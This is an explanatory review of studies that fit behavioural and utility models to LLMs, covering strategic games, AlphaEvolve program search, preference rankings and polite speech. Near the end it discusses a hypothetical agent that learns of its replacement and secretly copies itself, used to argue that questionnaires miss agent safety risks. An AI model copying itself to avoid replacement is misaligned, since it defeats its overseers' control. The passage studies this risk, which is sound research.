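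The reply works for games like those used in the fit, but if a model is recalling answers, its fitted level may fail to predict its choices as well as explain them when the game changes. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, estimated cognitive hierarchy levels in several versions of the guessing game. GPT-o1 was almost two steps ahead of people on average. When the target was four-thirds of the average instead of a fraction below 1, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess, GPT-o1's level fell to roughly that of people, and a forecast based on its level in the standard game would have been wrong.

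## Computer-written models of rock-paper-scissors play

A model that researchers designed to describe people could miss whatever drives an LLM's choices. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead had a computer write models of how people and four LLMs play rock-paper-scissors. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM repeatedly edits programs to improve their scores.

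### Fifteen bots

The Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play each move with probability 1/3. Nobody can exploit this strategy, but it wins only a third of rounds on average. A player who wants to do better has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

Wang and colleagues used 300-round games against 15 bots, each with a pattern to find. A win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The seven nonadaptive bots follow a fixed rule, such as copying the player's last move, 90% of the time. The eight adaptive bots look for patterns in the player's moves, predict the next move and play the one that beats it.

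The human data come from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per LLM.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1, the stronger LLMs at the time, won more often than people and found the bots' patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. The advantage was clearest against two bots that react to the previous round's outcome, where people and GPT OSS 120B won about as often as random play would. Neither people nor any of the LLMs did much better than random play against the most complex nonadaptive bot. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell during the game, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not process the growing game history well.

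People and LLMs played under different conditions, although the paper describes the LLM data as matched. Every LLM prompt contained a written record of all earlier rounds. People saw the moves and outcome after each round, but apparently had to remember earlier rounds. They also knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, which the published LLM prompt does not mention. Some of the LLMs' advantage may therefore come from the written record.

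### How the search works

1. The search starts from a short Python function. It takes in the latest round's moves and reward and a memory of the game so far, and it returns an updated memory and a value for each possible next move. The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities. At first, all three moves are equally likely.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one of the existing programs, a few others for comparison and all their scores. It then edits the program to raise its score.
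3. An optimiser fits the new program's parameters (at most ten) and tests them by cross-validation on two halves of the training games.
4. AlphaEvolve also measures how complicated the code is. The program and its two scores join the pool for the next edits.

The search used only the odd-numbered games. Wang and colleagues kept the even-numbered games for evaluation, but these were against the same 15 bots.

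Their measure of complexity is Halstead effort, which software engineers use to estimate how hard a program is to understand. It counts operators, such as = and +, and operands, the names and numbers that operators act on. If a program has η₁ distinct operators and η₂ distinct operands, which appear N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

effort = (η₁/2 × N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

The first bracket is meant to capture difficulty, and the rest measures size. For example, ignoring parentheses, the Rescorla-Wagner update V = V + A × (r − V) has four operators, each used once, and three operands, used five times in total. Its effort is (4/2 × 5/3) × 9 × log₂ 7, or about 84.

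Halstead effort depends on how the code is written, which is only loosely related to how complex the behaviour is. A programmer can enlarge a memory table from three entries to 27 by adding a few symbols, so a program that remembers more may score only slightly higher.

The search produced many programs of differing complexity that predicted about equally well. Wang and colleagues discarded any program that another matched or beat on both training likelihood and simplicity. From the rest, they kept the simplest program whose likelihood on the evaluation games was within 0.005 of the best.

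### Three baselines

The normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gives to the moves the agent made. The Nash equilibrium scores 1/3 for every agent, and all the other models did substantially better.

The second baseline extends experience-weighted attraction, a learning model that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999. It learns both from the payoff a player received and from the payoffs that other moves would have earned. Each move i has an attraction A_i, and N measures the amount of past experience:

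N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

A_i(t) = [φ·N(t−1)·A_i(t−1) + w_i·π_i(t)] / N(t)

π_i is the payoff that move i earned or would have earned, and w_i is 1 for the move played and δ for the others. The parameters ρ and φ set how quickly past experience fades. If δ is 0, the player learns only from payoffs it received, and if δ is 1, missed payoffs count just as much. The softmax rule turns the attractions into choice probabilities.

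Suppose all attractions start at 0, N starts at 1, ρ and φ are 0.9, and δ is 0.5. If a player chooses rock and loses to paper, the attraction of rock falls to −1/1.9, or −0.53. Scissors would have won 3 points, so its attraction rises to 0.5 × 3/1.9, or 0.79. Paper would have tied, so its attraction stays at 0.

Camerer and Ho's model cannot learn that an opponent plays differently after different moves. Wang and colleagues therefore extended it with separate attractions for every possible sequence of both players' last two moves and a forecast of the opponent's play. The programs they generated by search predicted choices significantly better than this extended model for all five agents.

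That is weaker evidence against hand-made models than it looks. Two players' moves over two rounds can form 81 combinations, so a 300-round game provides fewer than four observations of each on average. A version that remembered only one round would have nine combinations and could learn much faster. The programs that won the comparison mostly use those nine combinations.

The third baseline is a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that carries information from round to round but is hard to interpret. It predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the programs did, but it predicted the other three LLMs less well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The network therefore can't be used to estimate the best achievable prediction for those three LLMs, and nobody knows how close the programs come to it.

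### Predicting other agents

Wang and colleagues also tested each agent's program on the choices of the other agents. They first refitted the parameters to each agent's data, so the result shows how well the form of a program suits another agent and does not measure transfer. Refitting makes a success less informative and a failure more informative, because a program that fails still predicts badly after its parameters are adjusted.

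The program for people predicted people better than the LLMs' programs did, but it predicted the LLMs worse than their own programs did. This is good evidence that people and LLMs behaved differently in this environment. The program for GPT OSS 120B also predicted other agents poorly.

The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. The difference from the best-fitting program was 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. This suggests that the three LLMs played similarly, but it also means that programs with different parts fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices almost equally well.

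### Inside the programs

All five programs learn the value of moves from rewards, much like the models fitted to bandit tasks, and keep some record of the opponent's moves.

| Agent | Value table | Opponent model | Updates moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3×3×3 | 3 | no |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3×3×3 | 3×3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3×3×3 | 3×3 | yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 3×3×3 | 3×3×3 | yes |

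A 3×3×3 value table has a separate value for each next move after each combination of the two players' last moves, while GPT OSS 120B's program has one value per move.

An opponent model of size 3 tracks how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. A 3×3 model tracks these frequencies separately for each possible previous move by the opponent, so it can learn, for example, that the opponent usually plays paper after rock. The 3×3×3 model for GPT 5.1 uses the opponent's last two moves. None of these models allows for an opponent that is also modelling the player, so Wang and colleagues classify all five agents as level-1 players.

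Labels in the code and the paper can mislead, so the code still has to be read line by line. Wang and colleagues list a habit of repeating the last move among the features of Gemini 2.5 Flash's program, but the only habit term in its published code discourages repetition. GPT OSS 120B's program has a "switching bonus" that applies equally to its last two moves when they differ, so it can't favour switching from the latest move to the one before.

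### Do larger opponent models explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses that predict the data well, and do not claim that the programs show how an agent really decides. They go further in the lay summary of *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, where they give the LLMs' more complex record of the opponent's play as the likely reason for the LLMs' success.

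The bots' rules can be used to check this inference. The analysis in this subsection is not from the paper. In these programs, an opponent model contains only the opponent's own moves, while a 3×3×3 value table accounts for both players' last moves.

| Nonadaptive bots | What determines the bot's next move | Can a larger opponent model store the rule? | Can the value table store the best reply? |
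|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | its own last move | yes | yes |
| 3 and 4 | the player's last move | no | yes |
| 5 and 6 | its own last move and the last outcome | no | yes |
| 7 | its own last two moves and the last outcome | no | no |

The stronger LLMs had their clearest advantage over people against bots 5 and 6. These bots also react to the player's moves, so a record of the bot's moves alone cannot capture their rules. It might still pick up regular sequences that the bot produces when the player plays steadily. But the value table is better suited to these bots, and the human program also has a 3×3×3 value table.

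Another difference between the programs could explain the advantage just as well. The programs for the stronger LLMs also update the values of moves that the agent did not play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that sees its opponent's move can work out what all three moves would have earned, so it can update all three values each time it meets one of the nine combinations. If it learned only from the move it played, it would need up to 27 rounds instead of nine to cover every move in every combination once. The human program learns this slower way, which fits the finding that people took longer to find the patterns.

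The size of the human opponent model is also misleading. Bot 1 usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors, so in the long run it plays each move a third of the time. A player who only counted the bot's moves would learn nothing useful, yet people beat the simpler bots far more often than chance. Some players noticed such patterns consciously, and *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) quotes one who mentions seeing "a loop".

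The human program can detect the cycle because its record gives recent moves more weight. If each new move gets half the weight, the record after many repetitions of rock, paper, scissors is 57% scissors, 29% paper and 14% rock, so the largest share identifies the bot's last move. The program uses this record mainly to select which entries of the value table apply, whereas the Gemini programs use their 3×3 tables to predict the opponent's next move. Because of this difference, the relative sizes of the record and the tables are weak evidence of whether humans or Gemini remember more.

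Wang and colleagues checked whether the programs reproduce the agents' win rates. They fed each program the history of a real game one round at a time, and the moves it suggested won about as often as the agent's own moves. But the real agent produced that history, so the check doesn't show that the program could find the patterns by itself. A stronger test would have each program play whole games against the bots, first intact and then with a smaller opponent model or without updates for unplayed moves. The change that reduced wins the most would show which part contributed most to the program's performance.

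Other evidence is needed to show that the LLM works in the same way. Researchers could test it against opponents that require different amounts of memory. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) has a suitable set, which includes players that choose moves in fixed proportions and others that react to the other side's last move or last two moves. Researchers could also look inside the network. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports signs that LLMs playing a game of cooperation and defection form internal beliefs about the state of the world and use them in their choices. Comparable evidence from rock-paper-scissors would support the claim about opponent models much more directly than the programs do.

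### Choosing among near-equal programs

The 0.005 rule decides which program researchers interpret. Wang and colleagues kept a program for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a likelihood of 0.491, so the best program could have scored almost 0.496. That difference is negligible for a single move, but over a 300-round game it would make the actual sequence of moves about 20 times as probable under the better program. The evaluation set contains about 150 such games, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The rule can therefore discard a part of the program that captures something real but improves prediction only slightly.

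Simplicity is a sensible reason to prefer one program when explaining behaviour to readers, but a weaker reason to think the agent works that way, especially when the measure of simplicity depends on how the code is written. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) names this as a key challenge for the approach, since automated search can produce different programs with indistinguishable behaviour.

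To test whether their chosen programs were unusual, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the ideas in all the programs modelling people and Gemini 2.5 Pro that lay on the trade-off curve between fit and simplicity. Nearly all the programs included value learning, and most of those that fitted well included an opponent model. This supports the claimed similarities between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't test the claimed difference in the size of their opponent models. A program with a 3×3 opponent model might therefore have fitted the human data almost as well.

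The programs are also not independent, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of them with earlier programs in its prompt. The prompt told Gemini it was an expert in behavioural game theory and asked for models of "human behavior", even when the choices came from an LLM. Such a search was very likely to produce value learning and opponent models. The method searches a much wider space than a researcher could by hand, but human ideas about behaviour still influence which parts of that space it explores.

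*auto-psych* (2026) tested its search method on simulated choices from a known model. The best program the search found consistently matched the known model's responses better than any of the starting models did. However, the test compares only responses, so a program with a different mechanism could also pass.

### One game and one kind of opponent

Every bot in the study has a weakness that an attentive player can exploit, so tracking the opponent helps. Agents may do much less of it elsewhere. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six LLMs play rock-paper-scissors against one another for 50 rounds per pairing, and there may be no stable pattern to find in such games. Predicting the choices in them without refitting the programs would test whether they transfer. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest testing the programs on more games.

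The researchers ran one robustness check, in which they multiplied all payoffs by ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program scored 0.462 on these games, compared with 0.491 on the originals, which they call a relatively minor decline. Its margin over random play shrank by about 18%. The program may have fit worse, or Gemini's play may have been less predictable. The published prompt lists only moves and outcomes, not payoffs, so unless the researchers changed it for this check, Gemini's prompt was the same as in the original games. Either way, multiplying the payoffs changes neither the best replies nor the equilibrium, so this is a very mild test.

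The human program describes an average person. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone because most people played only one game. Some of the 411 people may have tracked the bots closely while others played almost at random, and a single program would not distinguish between them. The researchers acknowledge that expert players would probably model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

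The paper also discloses that three of its authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops AlphaEvolve and the Gemini models, and that Wang took part as a student researcher. These ties matter most for claims about how well AlphaEvolve works. They matter less for the higher win rates, which don't depend on the search and which GPT 5.1, a competitor's model, also achieved.

### Redundant parameters and spoken reasoning

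Other recent work tries to improve how program search chooses among models that fit equally well. It uses data from people, so it has no findings about LLMs, though its methods could be applied to them.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added two checks. A "Cleaner" looks for parameters that correlate strongly with one another or barely vary between people. It prompts the LLM to remove or merge them, and keeps the simpler program if it scores about as well on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. A "Validator" rejects programs that cheat, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict.

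On a planning task, when the search started from a simple learning model, removing both the Validator and the Cleaner lowered the average BIC from 221 to 158 (lower is better). Removing only the Cleaner hardly changed the average (218). The drop to 158 may not be a real improvement, because some of the programs broke the rules and results varied widely between runs. Good prediction evidently doesn't show that a program follows the rules.

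On a task in which the best option changes, the search also found an alternative to the standard model. The standard model uses separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, as in the April planet study. The new program has one learning rate and forgets the values of options a person hasn't chosen recently. It therefore makes the testable prediction that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to return to it.

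The Cleaner relies on differences between people, but Wang and colleagues fitted a single set of parameters to each LLM. The Cleaner would therefore need changes to work on their LLM data.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) added people's spoken thoughts to the search. In the study, 72 people thought aloud while making 19 risky choices. For each person, an LLM wrote models from the choices alone and then from the choices and the transcript. The transcripts improved prediction of held-out choices for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4% of people, adding the transcript moved the best model to a different family of mechanisms, most often from one that compares the options directly to one that calculates a combined value for each option.

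Some of those moves between families may be noise. The researchers ran each search ten times and kept the best result, with only ten held-out choices per person to judge it by. They don't report how often two sets of searches on the same choices end in different families, so it is unclear how many of the moves the transcripts caused.

The closest equivalent for an LLM is its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need this text, because the text does not always reflect what the LLM does. Researchers who used the reasoning in a search would have to show that it improves predictions of new choices, as Xie and colleagues did for people.

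## Utility models of what language models prefer

In the lotteries and games described so far, researchers set the payoffs in points or dollars, but many outcomes, such as a tax credit for parents or a ban on coal power, have no numerical payoff. To learn how an LLM ranks such outcomes, researchers ask it to choose between two at a time, over thousands of pairs, and estimate a utility for each outcome from the choices. A "preference" here means only a tendency to choose one outcome over another.

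### From pairs to a ranking

The usual model comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. Each outcome i has an average utility μ_i and a variance σ_i². Whenever the agent compares two outcomes, it draws a utility for each from a normal distribution and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of picking i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

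Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 when the two averages are the same and approaches 1 as i pulls ahead. The softmax rule has nearly the same shape, but assumes extreme-value errors instead of normal ones. (LLMs also have a softmax rule built in. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out, an LLM picks each word by applying softmax to its internal scores, so those scores can serve as utilities.)

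Suppose an LLM picks a vaccination programme over a forest in 84% of trials, and the forest over a museum in 69%. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of any two options' summed variances is 1, so the probability of each choice is Φ of the difference in average utility. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the vaccination programme's average utility is 1 higher than the forest's, and the forest's is 0.5 higher than the museum's. The zero point is arbitrary, and centring the three utilities on zero gives 0.83 for the vaccination programme, −0.17 for the forest and −0.67 for the museum.

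The third pair tests the utility model. The vaccination programme's utility is 1.5 higher than the museum's, so the LLM should pick the programme 93% of the time. If the LLM usually picked the museum, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of utilities would fit them. The test is weaker when each outcome has its own variance, because the model can then match any share above 69%. It becomes demanding again with 150 outcomes, because each outcome appears in many pairs and its one utility has to fit all of them.

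Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to LLMs in *Utility Engineering*. They report that LLMs' choices fit a consistent utility function, and that the fit improves as LLMs become more capable. They argue that LLMs are forming value systems that nobody explicitly programmed, and that developers should examine and shape these values directly instead of only correcting outward behaviour.

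### Rankings that predict new choices

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in June 2026 on seven LLMs: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four domains, each with between 136 and 168 outcomes. Three domains involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The LLMs saw each sampled pair in both orders.

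The researchers held back 5% of the pairs in each domain for testing. The fitted utilities predicted the LLM's choice on these pairs 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was at least 88.9% for every LLM in every domain.

Part of that accuracy comes from differences in the number of lives saved. In the religion domain, the three highest-ranked outcomes for every LLM save 1,000 people and the three lowest save one person, so a rule that always preferred the larger number would predict many of the choices. But accuracy was still 92.1% in the policy domain, where outcomes don't specify a number of lives. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal highest and a nationwide abortion ban lowest.

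These held-out pairs use the same question format as the fitted pairs, so they test the ranking's consistency only within that format. Buchanan and Foster found a similar limit in twelve LLMs choosing investments. The models ranked the options consistently, but how strongly they favoured an option changed when the researchers moved it or added an irrelevant third option.

### Do preferred outcomes improve the work?

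If an LLM's preferences work like a person's goals, the LLM should try harder when success brings about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four kinds of writing: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the LLM's text won. Each LLM wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third.

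Three other LLMs (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini) then judged which text was better without seeing the outcome. They judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The experiment had 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of LLM, task and domain.

The researchers used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt:

| Text expected to reflect the change | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
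|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Explicit request for maximum effort | no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| LLM told it is "world-class" | LLM told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Highly ranked outcomes made no detectable difference, and none of the 28 combinations of LLM and task showed a reliable benefit. Asking for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations and made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a highly ranked outcome added fewer than two words.

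The judges could therefore detect better writing, and the LLMs could produce it when asked. The LLMs were not already doing their best, because the request for effort easily improved on the children's hospital prompt. The highly ranked outcomes did not improve on it. Turning on reasoning for the essay task did not produce an effect.

The shares leave out ties, which made up more than half of the main comparisons (4,535 of 8,400). Counting each tie as half a win would bring the 51.2% closer to 50%.

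If utilities matter, the benefit should grow with the gap in utility between the two outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend, but the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest share of wins for the preferred outcome, at 57.3%. That group contains about 386 pairs, so its standard error is roughly 2.5 percentage points and the result is almost three standard errors above 50% (a calculation that is not in the paper). With ten groups, one such result may well be chance. Running more pairs with very large gaps would be an easy way to check.

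### What the null result refutes

The experiment is good evidence that an LLM that consistently ranks X above Y won't necessarily work harder for X than for Y. It does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the rankings are coherent, which Zhou and Ackerman reproduced.

They go on to suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because the preferences do not motivate behaviour. This goes further than the experiment supports, because an LLM can act on a ranking without extra effort. If a charity let an LLM decide which country's patients to treat first, a tendency to value some nationalities above others would harm patients through the choice itself, however carefully the LLM wrote up its decision.

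According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the LLMs' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are choices between options, much like the questions used to derive the utilities, so it makes sense that preferences predict them better.

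There is also some evidence that preferences can affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently LLMs work on an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. That result is hard to reconcile with a general gap between utilities and behaviour. The gap may be specific to short pieces of writing, where an LLM has few chances to give up.

In Zhou and Ackerman's own study, texts written for a harmful outcome lost more often than texts written for no outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals. The LLMs' output can evidently depend on what success would bring about. The researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained LLMs to avoid, and they did not estimate utilities for them, so it isn't clear whether the drop reflects a specific trained aversion or a very low utility. Most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main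 test were still good, such as saving one person instead of sixty. Placing the harmful outcomes on the same utility scale as those in the main test could distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they warn that goal-like behaviour could emerge in later models.

### Described situations and real ones

A broader argument applies to any preference that researchers measure by asking about described situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that such tests rely on an assumption they call scaffold-generalisation. A scaffold is the software that turns an LLM into an agent by feeding it information and carrying out its commands. The assumption is that an LLM's answers about a situation generalise to what an agent built on that LLM would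 do in it. They list four ways in which the two cases differ:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a short paragraph. An agent has to find them in a stream of messages, files and web pages.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can run code, send emails or do something that no researcher thought to list.
- **Interactions.** A questionnaire normally ends after one answer. An agent's actions change its environment, which affects what it faces next.
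- **Internal processing.** A scaffold structures the LLM's reasoning and planning, so the same LLM may process a real task differently from a question about it.

In one of their examples, an LLM is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent working at that company might see only an email about tomorrow's new version, between messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement and then think of copying itself. An LLM's answer of "no" to the question reveals little about whether the agent would ever copy itself, or about what else it might do.

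Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise utility engineering, among other methods. They concede that their case is preliminary and that whether answers generalise is an open empirical question. Their case can also be overstated, because an LLM receives both a described scenario and a real email as text. The difference between them is therefore one of degree and should shrink as test scenarios become more detailed.

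The argument also applies to the writing experiment. The sponsor's donation existed only as a sentence in the prompt, which also told the LLM to focus solely on the topic. An LLM that ignored a prize in a hypothetical competition might still respond to real consequences it could observe during a long task.

An LLM's estimated preferences can depend on how they are measured. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated LLMs' preferences from standard one-off questions and again from their choices in strategic games. In the questions, every LLM appeared to care a great deal about the environment, but the estimates from the games were substantially lower. The LLMs also appeared to care less about their partner's payoff in the games.

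### Can one utility function fit an LLM's prices?

An LLM can rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. It could always prefer a direct flight to one with a stop, yet value the direct flight at $40 more in one answer and $150 more in another. This matters for shopping and booking assistants that ask an LLM what a customer would pay and then use the answers to calculate the best purchase.

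Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a single utility function can reproduce such answers. The LLM read a description of a person's preferences and then answered two types of question. One type asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent. The researchers assume that the utility of an offer is the item's value in dollars minus its price:

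U(offer) = U(item) − price

They make no assumption about how the item's features determine its value. Each item simply gets its own number.

Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $400. If the LLM estimates that the customer would pay up to $380 for X and $520 for Y, then X is worth $80 more than its price and Y is worth $120 more. When asked to compare the offers directly, the LLM should answer that Y could cost another $40 before the two were equally good. If it answers that Y would have to be $10 cheaper, the results from the two formats differ by $50 and lead to different recommendations.

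Ford and colleagues also checked whether the direct comparisons agree with one another. If they do, the difference between X and Y should equal the difference between X and a third offer plus the difference between that offer and Y.

The study, published in August 2026, covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three customer descriptions for each. Every LLM answered 300 questions 15 times. The "error" columns show how far an LLM's average answers were from the best-fitting utility function, as a percentage of the typical price. The last two columns compare the two question formats over 48 pairs of offers.

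| LLM | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Formats disagree significantly | Formats favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
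| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

For all six LLMs, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the model's answers were self-consistent across all nine combinations of domain and customer. For five of the models, they could reject self-consistency in every individual combination.

Qwen 3.6 27B has the largest hotel error but the fewest significant disagreements, probably because its answers are noisy. If an LLM's answers vary a lot from one call to the next, its averages over 15 calls will be imprecise. That raises the error of the fit and also makes it harder to show that a disagreement is real, so a low number of significant disagreements is not evidence of consistency.

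The high hotel errors also need careful interpretation. The hotel questions cover only three rooms at various prices, so each fit has three free values to match 23 average answers. The flight questions cover 19 items, so each fit has up to 19 free values to match 38 answers. This extra flexibility would make the flight answers look more consistent even if the LLMs were equally inconsistent about both, and Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

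These results are compatible with the high accuracy of the Thurstonian rankings. Zhou and Ackerman asked one type of question and tested only which outcome the LLM chose, whereas Ford and colleagues tested whether two types of question gave the same dollar amounts. The answers to the two types favoured opposite offers in at most one pair in eight, so for simple choices the inconsistency matters much less than the number of significant disagreements suggests. A system that adds up the amounts over many items is more likely to be affected.

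People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed, and Ford and colleagues had no human data, so their study can't show whether LLMs are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. The study also concerns the LLM's judgment of what someone else would pay rather than the LLM's own preferences.

### Sharing a pot of money

Economists also use utility models to describe how people weigh their own payoff against fairness. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, fitted one to open-weight LLMs playing the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share p of a pot and keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player who only wants money offers nothing.

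The utility function follows a 1999 model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share that A keeps. The parameter α measures A's dislike of having more than B, and β measures A's dislike of having less. (This β is not an inverse temperature.) While A offers less than half, each additional percentage point offered reduces A's share by one point and the gap between A and B by two. If α is above 0.5, giving more therefore raises A's utility until the split is even, so A's best offer is exactly half.

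α was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine LLMs with estimates, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. (These values are converted from the logarithms in the paper.) Cook and colleagues cite a human average of 0.42 and conclude that most of these LLMs are more averse to inequality than people are. But an α of 1.5 and an α of 3.7 both predict that the LLM's best offer is half, so the difference between them only reflects how rarely the LLM strayed from that offer. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its parameters.

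The even splits also depended on the wording. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46% of the pot as Player A, but recommended offering about 1% as an adviser to Player A. When the researchers disguised the same game as a foreign-exchange trade, the offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr-Schmidt model can fit essentially any behaviour in this game, so its good fit is weak evidence for a stable dislike of inequality.

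*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found inequality weights close to zero, both in one-off questions and in games. This may differ from Cook and colleagues' result because the study estimated a separate weight for the partner's payoff. Cook and colleagues' function has no such term, so any kind of generosity raises α.

### Informing against being kind

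A utility model can also describe how an LLM balances two aims in a single remark. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues used a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the LLM picks one of four descriptive words or its negation.

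The model gives each remark a total utility:

U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

- U_inf is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the true number of stars.
- U_soc is higher when the remark leads the listener to expect more stars, which is pleasant to hear.
- U_pre is higher when the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a certain balance φ between informing and being kind. At φ = 1 the speaker wants to seem purely informative, and at φ = 0 purely kind.

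The three ω are the weights to estimate, along with φ. The softmax rule turns the total utilities into probabilities.

A remark can be used to infer how a speaker weighs different aims. Suppose a simpler speaker, who balances only the first two aims, is describing a cake that deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener assigns probability 0.8 to one star and 0.2 to two stars, for an average of 1.2 stars. After "not amazing", the listener considers one to four stars equally likely, for an average of 2.5. "Terrible" is more informative by ln 0.8 − ln 0.25, or 1.16, and "not amazing" is kinder by 1.3 stars. If the speaker puts weight φ on informing and 1 − φ on kindness, "terrible" wins when φ is above about 0.53. A speaker who usually says "not amazing" therefore has a lower φ.

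Murthy and colleagues first measured what each remark means to an LLM by asking it separately whether the remark was true of each star rating. They then fitted the weights to LLMs from the Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o generation, with and without reasoning.

Instructions to the LLMs shifted the model's estimates in the expected direction. Telling an LLM to be informative raised φ and the weight on information, and telling it to make the listener feel good lowered both. The estimates for people also moved as expected, with φ at 0.49 when they aimed to inform and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind, but the estimates for LLMs moved much further. Without any instruction, a small reasoning budget raised φ by 0.23, and a larger budget raised it no further.

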